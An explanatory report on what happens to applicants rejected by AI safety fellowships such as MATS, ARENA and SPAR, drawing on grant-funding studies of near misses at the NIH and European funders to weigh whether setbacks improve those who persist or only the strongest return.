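# What happens to rejected AI safety applicants: near misses, feedback and applying again

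## How many AI safety applicants are rejected, and at what stage?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Many people enter it through short fellowships and courses, which teach technical skills or pair a newcomer with an experienced researcher for a few months. Two of the best-known programmes, MATS and ARENA, reject about 19 of every 20 applicants. Not all of those rejected are weak candidates. Even at SPAR, a larger and less selective programme, mentors often have more strong candidates than places, so the people they accept and reject can differ very little, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*.

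It is hard to find out whether being rejected changes what applicants do next, partly because programmes publish far more about the people they accept than about the people they reject.

### The main programmes

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a full-time research fellowship of ten to twelve weeks in Berkeley and London. Its fellows work under mentors from AI companies, research institutes and government bodies. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that cohort, the largest up to then. MATS's advice to applicants says it selects about 4–7% of them. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), an applicant's log of the previous winter's round, gives a slightly higher figure of 8%, which the applicant had heard secondhand.

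ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning skills for safety work, received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 round. The summary of its impact report lists 30 offers, but the body lists 35 people selected. The second figure fits the rest of the report better, since eight of the 35 could not attend and 27 started. With 35 accepted, the acceptance rate was about 6%.

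SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is part-time and remote, with projects that last three months, so it can take many more people. It expected to accept over 200 for autumn 2025, and it offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, up from about 80. SPAR reports that in autumn 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Some of that difference must come from having more chances, but people who apply to more projects may also be better prepared or more committed.

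The other large programmes publish less about admissions. Constellation's Astra Fellowship is a funded five-month programme at a research centre in Berkeley. The Anthropic Fellows Program gives engineers and researchers four months of funding and mentorship from the AI company Anthropic, which says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Neither programme's page lists the number of applicants. BlueDot Impact, whose free online courses are a common first step into the field, also runs in-person programmes and makes grants. A search found no public acceptance rates for BlueDot.

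### Where MATS turns people away

*MATS fellow selection* (2026) is the only detailed public account of which applicants drop out at each stage. It is a website about MATS's tenth cohort, "10.0", which ran in summer 2026. The site was generated on 10 May 2026 and names no author or publisher. Whoever made it had access to five cohorts of application data and to mentors' evaluations of fellows, and addressed recommendations to the people designing the next round. This suggests that the creator was inside MATS or working for it, but nothing on the site confirms this.

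The site's tables are more trustworthy than its commentary. According to the commentary, the share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's grew across cohorts, but the table beside it shows a fall from 44% to 35%. (The education figures for 10.0 add up to only 75%, so some data is missing.) The commentary also gives the theory and computing infrastructure tracks higher pass rates than the empirical track at most stages, but the table shows the reverse. A stray note in the text, "Saved to project memory", suggests a language model wrote at least part of it.

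Applicants to 10.0 went through three stages. In the first they described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum. In the second, a language model scored the remaining applications against set criteria. For the empirical track, by far the most popular, the formula was:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

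In the third stage, applicants applied to particular streams. A stream is the project group of one mentor or team, and it chooses its own fellows. Each stream listed its acceptable candidates in order of preference. In the MATS data, "ranked" applicants are those who appeared on at least one of these lists. Applicants near the top of a list received offers, and those lower down went on a waiting list.

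The table below rearranges the counts in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* to show where each of the 2,203 applicants ended up.

| Where the application ended | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| First screen | 212 | 9.6% |
| Scoring of applications | 1,187 | 53.9% |
| Stream review, without a work test or interview | 285 | 12.9% |
| Invited to a work test or interview, not ranked | 330 | 15.0% |
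| Ranked, on the waiting list | 63 | 2.9% |
| Ranked, with an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Nearly two thirds of applicants were out before any stream reviewed them. Another 393 reached a work test, an interview or the waiting list but got no offer, about three for every person who received one. One applicant in the previous winter's round, yeedrag, spent about 22 hours applying to MATS, 13 of them on applications to individual streams, and got one work test but no place.

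In all, 804 people reached the stream stage, though the site's text gives a figure of about 600. The smaller figure probably refers to the empirical track alone, for which the table lists 638. Of the people who chose the empirical track, 6.4% received offers, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for computing infrastructure. These rates are only a rough guide to how hard each track is to enter, because the table counts people who chose several tracks under each one.

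Competition has grown, though unevenly. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184 completed applications for MATS cohort 6.0, 878 for 7.0, 1,454 for 8.0, 1,296 for 9.0 and 2,210 for 10.0 (2,203 after removing seven duplicates). The number of places has not kept up with applications. MATS had 98 fellows in summer 2025, which should be cohort 8.0 by the numbering. Between that summer and the next, applications rose by 52% and the number of fellows by 22%. At ARENA, applications rose from about 370 to 571 between two successive rounds, while the class shrank from 29 people to 27.

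The latest rounds at MATS and ARENA don't match a guess made in the comments under *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter guessed that acceptance rates had stayed largely constant for about two years because capacity grew with interest. That may well have been true of the commenter's example, Pivotal, a research fellowship that went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

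### Kinds of rejected applicant

Knowing the stage at which someone dropped out is not the same as knowing why, and what they should do next depends on why. Roughly four kinds of applicant end up with the same answer:

- Near misses would have suited the programme, which ran out of places.
- Some people need more training first, such as an introductory course or a first supervised project.
- Long shots would probably not suit the work even after more training.
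- Others applied in the wrong track. A policy specialist may have applied for a technical fellowship, or an experienced professional may have applied for a fellowship when a job would have made more sense.

A fifth group falls outside this scheme because the obstacles they face are unrelated to ability. They can't get a visa, can't move, can't spare the time or can't make the dates. Personal circumstances stop even successful applicants, including eight people whom ARENA selected but who could not come. Programmes can remove some of these obstacles. MATS pays a stipend, provides housing and covers the J1 visa for the United States. People who still can't get that visa can often join from London, although MATS offers no visa support there.

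The kinds of rejected applicant don't correspond neatly to the stages. Wrong-track applicants, for example, can fail at more than one stage. The scoring for MATS's empirical track multiplied research skills by 1.0 if a person's experience directly matched the streams they had applied to, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. A researcher rated 8 out of 10 would get 4.0 points towards the composite with directly relevant experience but only 2.4 with distant experience, so a very good researcher from another field could fail at that point. They could also pass it and then find that no mentor wanted their particular skills, which SPAR gives as a common reason for turning down brilliant applicants.

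The line between "needs training" and "long shot" is even less reliable, because it depends on predicting how much someone will improve. The MATS tables don't divide the 2,077 people without an offer into these groups, so nobody outside MATS can say how many were near misses. The 63 people on the waiting list are the safest to count as near misses, because a stream had already judged each of them acceptable.

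### Near misses, narrow wins and the threshold comparison

A near miss is an applicant who fell just below the cutoff for acceptance or funding, and a narrow win is one who landed just above it. Researchers compare these two groups to estimate the effect of acceptance, because comparing everyone accepted with everyone rejected gives the wrong answer.

Comparing programmes' reported success rates with the outcomes of rejected applicants would overstate how much the programmes helped. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI safety, and Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort have full-time AI safety roles. But both programmes select people for skill and commitment, which would have helped them find such work anyway. When ARENA's 2026 course ended, six of its 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had received their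 offers before the course began, so a comparison with rejected applicants would have wrongly credited ARENA with those jobs.

The threshold comparison avoids this problem. In an invented example, a funder scores applicants from 0 to 100 and funds everyone who gets 70 or more. Five years later, 80% of the funded group and 40% of the rejected group still do research. That 40-point gap reflects both the effect of the money and whatever made the funded group score higher. The threshold comparison therefore uses only applicants near the cutoff, such as narrow winners who scored 70 or 71 and near misses who scored 68 or 69. A difference that small can depend on which reviewer read the application. If 62% of the narrow winners and 55% of the near misses are still in research, the estimated effect of funding is 7 percentage points.

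Economists call the full version a regression discontinuity. They fit one trend line to the outcomes below the cut-off and another to the outcomes above it, then measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. This keeps the small remaining difference in scores from being mistaken for an effect of funding. The method fails if applicants can manipulate their own scores to get over the cut-off, or if something besides funding also changes there. It also needs many applicants close to the cut-off, and its result applies only to them. An applicant far below it, with a score of 30, might respond quite differently to funding or rejection.

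Identifying near misses also requires a cutoff, and SPAR has no common one because each mentor decides separately. In autumn 2025, its most popular project drew 249 applications and its least popular drew five, so the same person could be rejected from one and easily get into the other. MATS has a similar problem. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it makes offers through a matching process that uses both mentors' and applicants' rankings, so a person can miss out because of which streams they chose and who else chose the same ones.

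MATS 10.0 used a single composite score with a cut-off to decide which empirical applicants the streams would review. If the summary in the selection analysis is right, comparing people just above and just below that cut-off would show almost nothing about the effect of a fellowship. Streams ranked almost nobody from the bottom tenths of those who got through, so people just above the cut-off were hardly more likely to get a place than people just below it.

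Among applicants who reached the streams, the composite only weakly predicted who was ranked. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one had the higher composite about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The alternative is to compare, within each stream, the last people with offers to the first people on the waiting list. This would be fair in principle, but with 63 people on the waiting list across all the streams, it would take many cohorts to detect anything except a very large effect.

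## What happened to scientists who narrowly missed a grant?

MATS has too few applicants near the cut-off to compare those just above it with those just below, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has far more. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed 1,184 junior scientists who applied for one of the NIH's main grants and scored very close to the cut-off. Those who just missed were more likely to disappear from the NIH's records over the next ten years. Among those who stayed, though, the scientists who had missed wrote highly cited papers at a higher rate than those who had won.

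### The grant and the applicants

The R01 is the NIH's oldest and most common type of grant, and in this study it averaged $1.3 million over five years. At some universities, winning one can put a young scientist on a sure path to tenure, according to Kellogg Insight's *Early Career Failures Can Make You Stronger in the Long Run* (2019), an article from the business school where the study's three authors worked. NIH (2026) reports that 1,144 of 6,065 early-stage applicants (19%) received an R01 or an equivalent grant in the 2025 fiscal year. The scientists in the study probably had better odds, because success rates fell between 1985 and 2015.

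Panels of scientists review NIH applications. During the study period, about half of all applications were eliminated before the panel discussed them and never got a score. Each panel member scored the rest from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst), and the NIH averaged these scores and multiplied by 100. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant had therefore already passed the first cut, which puts them well above the typical rejected applicant.

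The cut-off varied between panels and years, and Wang and colleagues had to infer it. For each panel in each year, they set it at the third-worst score that won funding, so only two funded applications scored worse than the cut-off. They then kept applicants who scored within five points of it, on a scale from 100 to 500.

Their database held 778,219 R01 applications from 1985 to 2015, but they drew the sample from new applications made between 1990 and 2005. They used the five earlier years to help identify who was new to the NIH, and the ten later years to follow what happened to the applicants. "Junior" applicants were those who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years, whatever their age. The final sample had 623 near misses and 561 narrow wins.

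The two groups looked alike before the decision. The researchers compared them on 11 characteristics, including sex, years since first publication, earlier R01 applications, number of papers, citations, team size and how many R01s their institution had won, and found no significant difference on any. Nor did they find significant bunching of scores just on the winning side of the line, which would have suggested manipulation. Dashun Wang, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that the groups were "identical twins" in career terms.

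### Who disappeared

A year after the decision, the share of applicants who were still active was 11.2 percentage points lower in the near-miss group than in the narrow-win group. Applicants counted as active if they held an NIH grant or applied for one, even unsuccessfully, at some later point.

Part of the gap in the early years arose because narrow winners had five-year grants and counted as active for as long as those lasted. The gap in year seven is more informative, because the original grants would normally have run out by then. It was still 11.8% (p = 0.002), and it shrank after that.

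The authors also ran a threshold comparison in two stages, because funding didn't follow the scores perfectly. In simplified form:

predicted funding = a + b × (score beat the cut-off) + controls

later outcome = c + λ × (predicted funding) + controls

The first line estimates how much scoring on the winning side of the cutoff raised the chance of a grant. The second relates people's later careers to the chance predicted by the first line, instead of to whether they got the money, because getting it might also reflect connections or persistence. The controls include earlier publications, year and institution. The coefficient λ is the effect of winning, and reversing its sign gives the effect of a near miss.

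By this estimate, one near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points, or about one extra departure for every eight near misses. That is a large effect for a few points' difference in a panel's average score. This result is also more reliable than the other half of the study, because it counts everyone who applied and doesn't depend on who chose to stay.

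Many winners also fail to stay funded. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* (Haggerty and Fenton, 2018) tracked 1,496 scientists who won their first R01 or equivalent from one NIH institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 43% had failed to win another. This is a different measure, because it counts people who applied again without success, but it suggests that a near miss adds to losses that are already high.

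The NIH records don't show where the scientists who disappeared from them went. Kellogg Insight calls disappearance "a good indication" that they had given up research, which goes further than the data. A scientist who never applies to the NIH again may have moved to a drug company, left the country, found another funder or joined a colleague's laboratory. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people with doctorates who leave science often end up at large, high-paying employers. All of these departures are losses to the NIH, but some may not be losses to medicine or to the scientists themselves.

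### What the people who stayed achieved

Near misses and narrow winners who remained active published about the same number of papers per person over the following ten years, but the two groups differed in how much other scientists cited them. A paper counted as a "hit" if it was in the top 5% by citations for its field and year.

| Papers by people who stayed active | Near misses | Narrow winners |
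|---|---|---|
| Hits, years 1–5 | 16.1% | 13.3% |
| Average citations, papers from years 1–5 | 32.3 | 27.0 |
| Average citations, papers from years 6–10 | 32.3 | 28.8 |
| Reports of clinical trials, years 1–10 | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Cited by at least one clinical trial, years 1–10 | 34% | 28.4% |

(The citation averages cover the first five years after each paper came out.)

Both groups had hit rates far above the average scientist's 5%, and the near misses kept a similar lead in hits over the narrow winners in years six to ten. They did this despite receiving $0.29 million less NIH funding per person in the first five years, a difference that disappeared in the second five. The authors looked for other funders that might have made up the difference and found none. Narrow winners also received more from the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of non-medical science, in the first five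 years.

The $0.29 million is surprisingly small next to a grant worth $1.3 million. The most likely reason is that many near misses won other NIH funding fairly soon. If so, the setback they overcame was often a delay of a year or two, and the study is weaker evidence about people who go without funding for longer.

The evidence for the performance gap is weaker than the simple comparisons suggest. Their p-values are below 0.001, but they treat every paper as a separate observation, and one scientist may write dozens. The threshold estimates allow for this and are much less certain. In those estimates, a near miss raised the chance that a paper became a hit by 6.1 percentage points (p = 0.041) and raised average citations by 9.67 per paper, or 34% (p = 0.046). The first p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect on hits of just above zero to about 12 points.

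Counting hit papers per person gives a less certain result. Near misses were ahead by 19%, or about two hit papers each over ten years, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.107). The threshold version of the analysis gives 3.6 extra hit papers per person (p = 0.098). Near misses came out ahead on every measure of impact, but about 1,200 scientists are too few to establish how big the advantage is.

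The data also contain some errors about who wrote which papers. The authors used an algorithm to match scientists to papers and checked it against a set of Google Scholar profiles. About 85% of the papers it assigned to a person were on that person's profile, and it found 71% of the papers listed on the profiles. Such errors would mostly make differences between near misses and narrow winners harder to detect, unless the algorithm worked better for one group. It could have worked better for narrow winners, because it used papers from NIH grants as its starting point and all narrow winners had a grant. The authors tried other matching methods and got similar results.

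The bigger problem is that all these comparisons exclude the people who dropped out. The two groups were alike on the day of the decision, but they may stop being comparable once more people drop out of one than the other. The advantage also isn't the effect of a near miss on the average applicant, because it is measured only among those who stayed. If the people who left wrote no more hit papers, the near-miss group's extra departures would cancel most or all of its 19% lead in hits per person. This is a rough calculation, since some of those who left surely kept publishing, but it doesn't suggest that failure makes people stronger.

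### Did the weaker scientists simply leave?

The obvious alternative is the screening hypothesis, in which rejection drives out weaker or less determined people and so raises the average of those who remain, even though nobody has improved.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 scientists. In each, half the scientists write hit papers 20% of the time and half 10% of the time, so both groups average 15%. If rejection drives 12 of the weaker scientists out of the near-miss group and nobody leaves the other group, the near-miss average rises to 15.7%. An observer who saw only the scientists who stayed might conclude that rejection had helped them, even though nobody's hit rate had changed.

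Wang and colleagues first used people's records from before the decision to check whether rejection had screened out weaker scientists. Near misses who left had weaker records than those who stayed, but so did narrow winners who left. Among those who stayed, the two groups' earlier records did not differ significantly. If rejection did screen more strictly than winning, it must have selected for something missing from the data, such as determination.

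To deal with that possibility they used a procedure that they call conservative removal:

1. They worked out what share of each group had stayed active. The share was higher among narrow winners.
2. They looked at what the narrow winners published after the decision and picked out those with the fewest hits and the most papers. These people did the most to pull down their group's hit rate.
3. They deleted them from the narrow-win group until the same share of each group remained.
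4. They compared the trimmed group with the near misses, whom they left as they were.

The procedure is "conservative" because it favors the narrow winners, using hindsight to remove those whose later papers lowered the group's average most. If rejection screened out the less talented or less determined near-miss applicants, it is unlikely to have removed exactly the people who would have done worst later, so it should have raised the near-miss average by less.

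Even so, the odds that a paper was a hit were 17% higher for the near misses than for the trimmed group of narrow winners. Before trimming, they had been 25% higher in the first five years and 19% higher in the next five. The citation gap also remained, as did the threshold estimates for hit rate and citations, but the estimate for hits per person was not significant.

This is decent evidence against the simple version of screening, in which rejection removes people with fixed weaknesses. It is less useful if people decided whether to return after seeing how their later work turned out, and a later replication disputes the study on this point.

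### The search for an explanation

If the near misses really did improve, something must have changed in how they worked. The authors tested several possibilities.

| Possible explanation | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More original work | Chance of publishing highly novel papers | No significant effect (p = 0.291) |
| Better collaborators | Team size, number of institutions, citation record of the most eminent co-author | No significant effect on any (p > 0.1) |
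| A new research direction | Overlap in topics between earlier and later papers | No significant effect (p > 0.7) |
| A move into popular topics | Chance of publishing on the year's most common topics | A hint under one of three definitions (p = 0.067) |
| A change of institution | Share who moved within ten years | 40% of near misses, 42% of narrow winners (p = 0.515) |

The near misses also kept their lead in a count of only the papers on which they were first or last author, the positions that usually mark the people who led the work. Their lead therefore didn't come just from joining the projects of more successful colleagues. Controlling for all of these explanations together slightly increased the estimate for hits, to 7.1 points.

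The authors also checked whether the near misses had stayed the same while the narrow winners got worse, perhaps by growing complacent or feeling bound to the project they had promised. They compared the near misses with clear winners, whose scores beat the cut-off by 10 to 20 points. Before the decision, the clear winners had stronger records, averaging 2.3 recent hit papers against 1.7 for the near misses. Ten years later, after conservative removal, the two groups performed about equally. The authors take this as a sign that the near misses had caught up.

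This check is weaker than it looks, because the clear winners had won grants too. If winning makes people complacent, it could have held back both sets of winners, and the near misses would have caught up without improving. The authors also found no significant improvement in the narrow winners' papers between years one to five and years six to ten. This is evidence against the idea that an old project had temporarily limited them, but it doesn't rule out a lasting loss of drive.

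The remaining possible explanations are things the data don't record, and the paper suggests effort or grit. Dashun Wang joked to Kellogg Insight that perhaps everyone in the near-miss group had started getting up half an hour earlier, and that he would have no way of knowing. But hidden selection is just as invisible as hidden effort, so failing to find a mechanism in the data rules out neither.

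### How much carries over to AI safety?

These scientists were already working in research when they applied. In recent years the median age at a first R01 or equivalent has been about 42, according to NIH (2026). The age may have been different in the 1990s, but the study's applicants had been through years of training and had research records for reviewers to judge. The NIH makes its awards to institutions, not individuals, so each scientist also applied through an institution. Many people who apply to MATS or ARENA have no such training, research record or institution, and for some of them the fellowship would have been their first research position.

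Narrowly missing an R01 may have been a heavier blow than being rejected by an AI safety program, because much more money was at stake, and perhaps tenure. But an established scientist has years invested in the field and strong reasons to try again, while a software engineer rejected from a three-month fellowship can keep the job they already have. So it's hard to say whether AI safety loses a larger or smaller share of its near misses. The figure of 12.6 points is evidence that a narrow rejection can push capable people out, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how many people AI safety loses.

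The advantage among those who stayed is even harder to apply to AI safety applicants. It rests on ten years of citations in biomedicine, for people whose applications fell within a few points of the cut-off. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they widened the band to 25 points and adjusted for scores, but they say they can't tell how far the findings extend beyond near misses. An applicant whom MATS screens out at the first stage isn't in a comparable position, and most rejected applicants can't tell whether they were close. Wang and colleagues also warn against using their results to justify obstacles for junior scientists, since anyone an obstacle drives out can't benefit from it.

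## Does a setback improve those who persist, or do only the strongest return?

The NIH study left open why the near misses who stayed wrote highly cited papers at a higher rate than the narrow winners. Rejection may have made them better scientists, or the strongest may have been the most likely to come back. In 2025 another team repeated the comparison with data from six other funders and concluded that the second explanation was more likely. Their case is plausible but unproven, and Wang and colleagues could make some good replies.

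The same team also tested the opposite pattern, in which early winners go on to win more. Both patterns depend heavily on who applies again, and the effect on winners is better established.

### Early winners keep winning

The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to make later success more likely than ability alone would explain. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in 1968 and named it after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. It is hard to measure because talented people tend to do well both early and late, even if the first success didn't help them.

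*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) avoids this problem by studying grant applicants in the Netherlands who were close to a funding cut-off. Recent PhDs there can apply to the national research council for a "Veni" grant of €250,000, and later for a mid-career grant of up to €800,000. Every Veni winner scores higher than every loser, so the study could compare applicants ranked one or two places above the cut-off with those ranked one or two places below it.

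| Later outcome | Near misses | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10–16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Four years after the decision, narrow winners had received about €40,000 more per person in later Dutch and European grants than near misses had. After eight years the difference was about €180,000, and the winners had received more than twice as much as the near misses, even without counting the Veni.

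Bol and colleagues attribute a "substantial portion" of the gap in mid-career grants to near misses applying less often. They don't give an exact share, but their percentages allow a rough estimate. Among near misses, 40% applied and 10% won, so 25% of those who applied succeeded. Among narrow winners, 59% applied and 26% won, a success rate of 44%. If near misses had applied as often as narrow winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won, which closes 30% of the gap. If narrow winners had applied as rarely as near misses, about 18% of them would have won, which closes about half of it. Applying less therefore explains between 30% and 50% of the gap, assuming that the people who didn't apply would have done about as well as those who did. Supplementary analyses ruled out that near misses had left academia or moved abroad, so those who didn't apply had chosen not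 to.

The rest of the gap comes from winners' higher success rate when they did apply. After the decision, publications, citations and the h-index (a combined measure of the two) showed no jump at the cut-off, so better research doesn't seem to be the reason. Winners may have had more time to write a good proposal, or the earlier grant may have impressed reviewers. Wang and colleagues point out that the Dutch system counts past grants as a merit in later competitions, so some Matthew effect is built into the rules.

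The Dutch comparison of research records also bears on the setback effect. It covered applicants near the cutoff whether or not they applied again, and found no sign that the near misses had built stronger records than those who narrowly succeeded.

Evidence from European Research Council (ERC) grants is more mixed. In *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023) studied 3,683 winning and 3,094 rejected applications from 2007 to 2013 that had reached the second stage of review. Near the cut-off, winning made no significant difference for up to nine years to how much applicants published, how often they appeared in top journals or how much others cited them, except among physicists with starting grants. Winners' later papers acknowledged more EU grants, but the total number of funders was about the same in both groups, so the rejected applicants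 had apparently found money elsewhere.

That is a Matthew effect for EU money but not for funding as a whole. The measure is crude, though, because it counts every funder named in a paper, including those that supported only a co-author, and doesn't show how much anyone received.

The ERC study offers little evidence on whether a setback helps those who persist, because the researchers removed 720 rejected applications by people who later won an ERC grant, nearly a fifth of all the rejected applications at that stage. They did this so that the same person wouldn't appear on both sides of the comparison. The number is encouraging for anyone thinking of trying again, but the removal left the comparison group without many of its most successful persisters.

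### Repeating both studies at six funders

In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) tested both effects on the same 109,624 applications to 14 programmes at six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom. eLife published the study as a reviewed preprint, with the reviewers' comments but before any revision. The paper reverses the usual labels, using "near-miss" for someone who narrowly won funding and "near-hit" for someone who narrowly didn't. This report keeps the terms' earlier meanings.

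Among all applicants, 26% of those who won early-career funding later won more from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who lost. Near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, from a sample of 1,699. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from differences between the applicants rather than from the grant. The estimated chance that narrow losers are actually more likely than narrow winners to win later funding is about 9%.

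The results behind the average also vary widely. In Luxembourg, 46% of narrow winners and only 14% of near misses won later funding, an even wider gap than the Dutch one. At Canada's main health research funder, near misses did better than narrow winners (50% against 38%), though this could be chance.

To look beyond the applicants near the line, Traag and colleagues built a statistical model of all applicants. In the model, each applicant has a hidden "quality" that review scores and citations reflect imperfectly. The model estimates what an early grant changed for people of the same quality. For an applicant of average quality, the modelled chance of applying again within five years was 36% after a win and 29% after a rejection. Reviewers didn't favor the earlier winners, whose scores were slightly lower if anything, although this result varied with the funder and the assumptions. So at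 these funders, the Matthew effect came mostly from applicants' decisions about whether to try again. Bol and colleagues had found the same mechanism in the Netherlands, but they had also found a higher success rate for earlier winners, which Traag and colleagues mostly didn't find.

The setback effect held up less well. The authors measured impact by dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, then averaging across a person's papers, so a score of 2 means twice the usual number. They took people near the line who applied again exactly five years later and looked at papers from the years in between. Near misses averaged 6.35 and narrow winners 3.90. This is a big gap in the direction that Wang and colleagues had reported, and on that basis the authors say that the effect replicates. It did not survive several other comparisons:

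- Over ten years instead of five, no funder showed the effect.
- Among everyone near the line, including people who never applied again, near misses and narrow winners had almost the same citation rates after the decision.
- In the model of all applicants, winning an early grant raised later citation rates. This result is fragile, because it reversed when the authors assumed a closer link between citations and quality.
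- Only the Austrian Science Fund showed a significant effect on its own. Two funders leaned the same way, two leaned the other way, and the Wellcome Trust had nobody near the line who had applied again.

One of the reviewers whose comments accompany *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* thought the paper understated the last point, because the tables seemed to show that the Austrian funder alone drove the effect. Another reviewer noted that nobody had explained why Austria was different, and asked whether it had unusual rules for people who reapply or many competing funders. Austria was also the only place where early losers later won funding more often overall than early winners, by 23% to 16%, so something about its system may be producing both results.

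The ten-year result deserves less weight than it first seems to, because it appears in a single sentence of the paper's methods section and a reviewer asked to see the analysis.

Comparing everyone near the line gives better evidence, because the result doesn't depend on who came back. But it doesn't rule out a real improvement among those who persist. Suppose a third of near misses apply again, and rejection raises their citation rate by the full 2.45 points. If nothing changed for the others, the average for all near misses would rise by only about 0.8 points, which would be much harder to detect.

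### How selection can look like improvement

Traag and colleagues think the five-year gap is probably an example of collider bias. A collider is anything that two other things both affect. Here it is the decision to apply again, which can depend both on whether someone won the first time and on how well their research is going. Among people who applied again, winning and citations can look related even if neither affects the other. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which ran the study, suggests in its announcement, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, that people who lost are more likely to try again if their work goes well in the meantime.

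In an invented example, 100 applicants narrowly succeed and 100 narrowly miss. In each group, 50 later do strong work, which scores 3, and 50 do weak work, which scores 1. Rejection doesn't change anyone's work, so both groups average 2.0.

Half of the winners apply again, whether their work is strong or weak, so 25 strong and 25 weak people return, with an average of 2.0. Near misses are more cautious and apply again only if their work is going well, so 40 of the 50 strong ones return and none of the weak ones do. Their average is 3.0, one point higher than the winners' average.

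Wang and colleagues couldn't detect this kind of selection by checking earlier records. Two people may be identical on the day of the decision and make different choices five years later, after one has published a hit and the other hasn't.

The ten-year comparison counted scientists as "active" only if they had an NIH application or grant after the ten years were over. Success with their earlier papers could therefore have influenced who was left to study.

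### When the removal test fails

Wang and colleagues' conservative removal test identifies the weakest winners by their later records, so it might seem to solve the collider problem.

In the example it doesn't. Fifty winners and 40 near misses applied again, so the test deletes the ten weakest winners. That leaves 25 strong and 15 weak winners:

(25 × 3 + 15 × 1) ÷ 40 = 2.25

The near misses still average 3.0. Their lead has shrunk, but they are still 0.75 points ahead even though rejection improved nobody. The test removes weak winners without restoring the 25 strong winners who never applied again.

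As long as the test deletes only weak winners, the gap that remains in this example is:

gap = 2 × (strong near misses who return − strong winners who return) ÷ people left in each group

With 40 strong near misses, 25 strong winners and 40 people left in each group, the formula gives 0.75. It also shows when the test is reliable. In the table, 25 strong and 25 weak winners return, as before, and only the near misses' behavior varies.

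| Strong near misses who return | Weak near misses who return | Near misses' average | Winners' average before removal | Winners' average after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 25 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 2.43 | 2.00 | 2.43 |
| 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |

In the middle row, strong people return at the same rate whether they won or lost, and the false gap disappears. In the bottom row, rejection discourages everyone, especially weak people, so the test overcorrects and puts the winners ahead. The test gives a false positive only in the top row, where strong near misses return more often than strong winners.

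The same reasoning works for any spread of scores, not only for the simplified case of two types of scientist. If rejection helped nobody and winning harmed nobody, then, chance aside, near misses can stay ahead after the removal only if, above some level of later success, more near misses than winners came back.

### Do strong near misses return more often than strong winners?

At first sight, selection alone seems unlikely to be the explanation, because winners returned more often than rejected applicants in all three datasets. The Dutch figures were 59% for winners and 40% for rejected applicants, and the modelled figures for the six funders were 36% and 29%. At the NIH, the share who stayed active was about 12 points higher among winners. For selection to explain everything, rejection would have to deter enough weak applicants to cause this overall drop, while making strong applicants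 *more* likely to apply than if they had won.

This could happen because a strong scientist who already has a grant may not need another yet, while an equally strong near miss still needs the money. The replication's design could add to this, since its citation comparison includes only people who applied again exactly five years later. A strong winner who applied again after three or seven years might not be counted.

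The same explanation is less plausible for the NIH, where an application counted no matter how late it came. A five-year grant might delay a strong winner's next application, but it is less clear why it would stop them from ever applying again. For that to happen, strong winners would have to leave for industry or find other funders more often than equally successful near misses did.

Traag and colleagues ran a simulation to show that the removal test can fail, but the simulation doesn't show that the test did fail. They assumed that 20% of winners apply again regardless of their citations, while the most cited 10% of rejected applicants all apply again and the rest never do. The near misses who return therefore look better, and removing weak winners doesn't correct this bias. But they assumed the behavior in dispute, and in an extreme form.

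In the real data from the six funders, near misses who applied again had slightly higher citation rates even before the first decision than narrow winners who applied again (4.79 compared with 4.24). This would be expected if weaker near misses were less likely to reapply, but the difference could easily be chance.

In the Dutch results, by contrast, 25% of the near misses who entered the mid-career competition won, compared with 44% of the earlier winners. If only the strongest near misses had entered, they should have done better. Either they weren't an especially strong group, or the advantages of having had the first grant outweighed their strength.

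Traag and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test the mechanism directly. For privacy reasons, the funders gave them only totals and averages for each person, so they couldn't see whether near-miss applicants tended to apply again soon after a successful paper. Selection is their best explanation for the pattern, but nobody has yet observed it.

### What Wang and colleagues could reply

Their best reply may be a check already in the supplement to their 2019 paper. They dropped NIH applications from the definition of "active" and counted anyone who had published at least one paper during the period. Near misses still had a higher hit rate and more citations than narrow winners, and the difference remained significant after conservative removal. Selection by who applied again can't explain this result, because inclusion no longer depended on applying again. Publishing one paper is also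 an easy requirement for someone who has competed for an R01.

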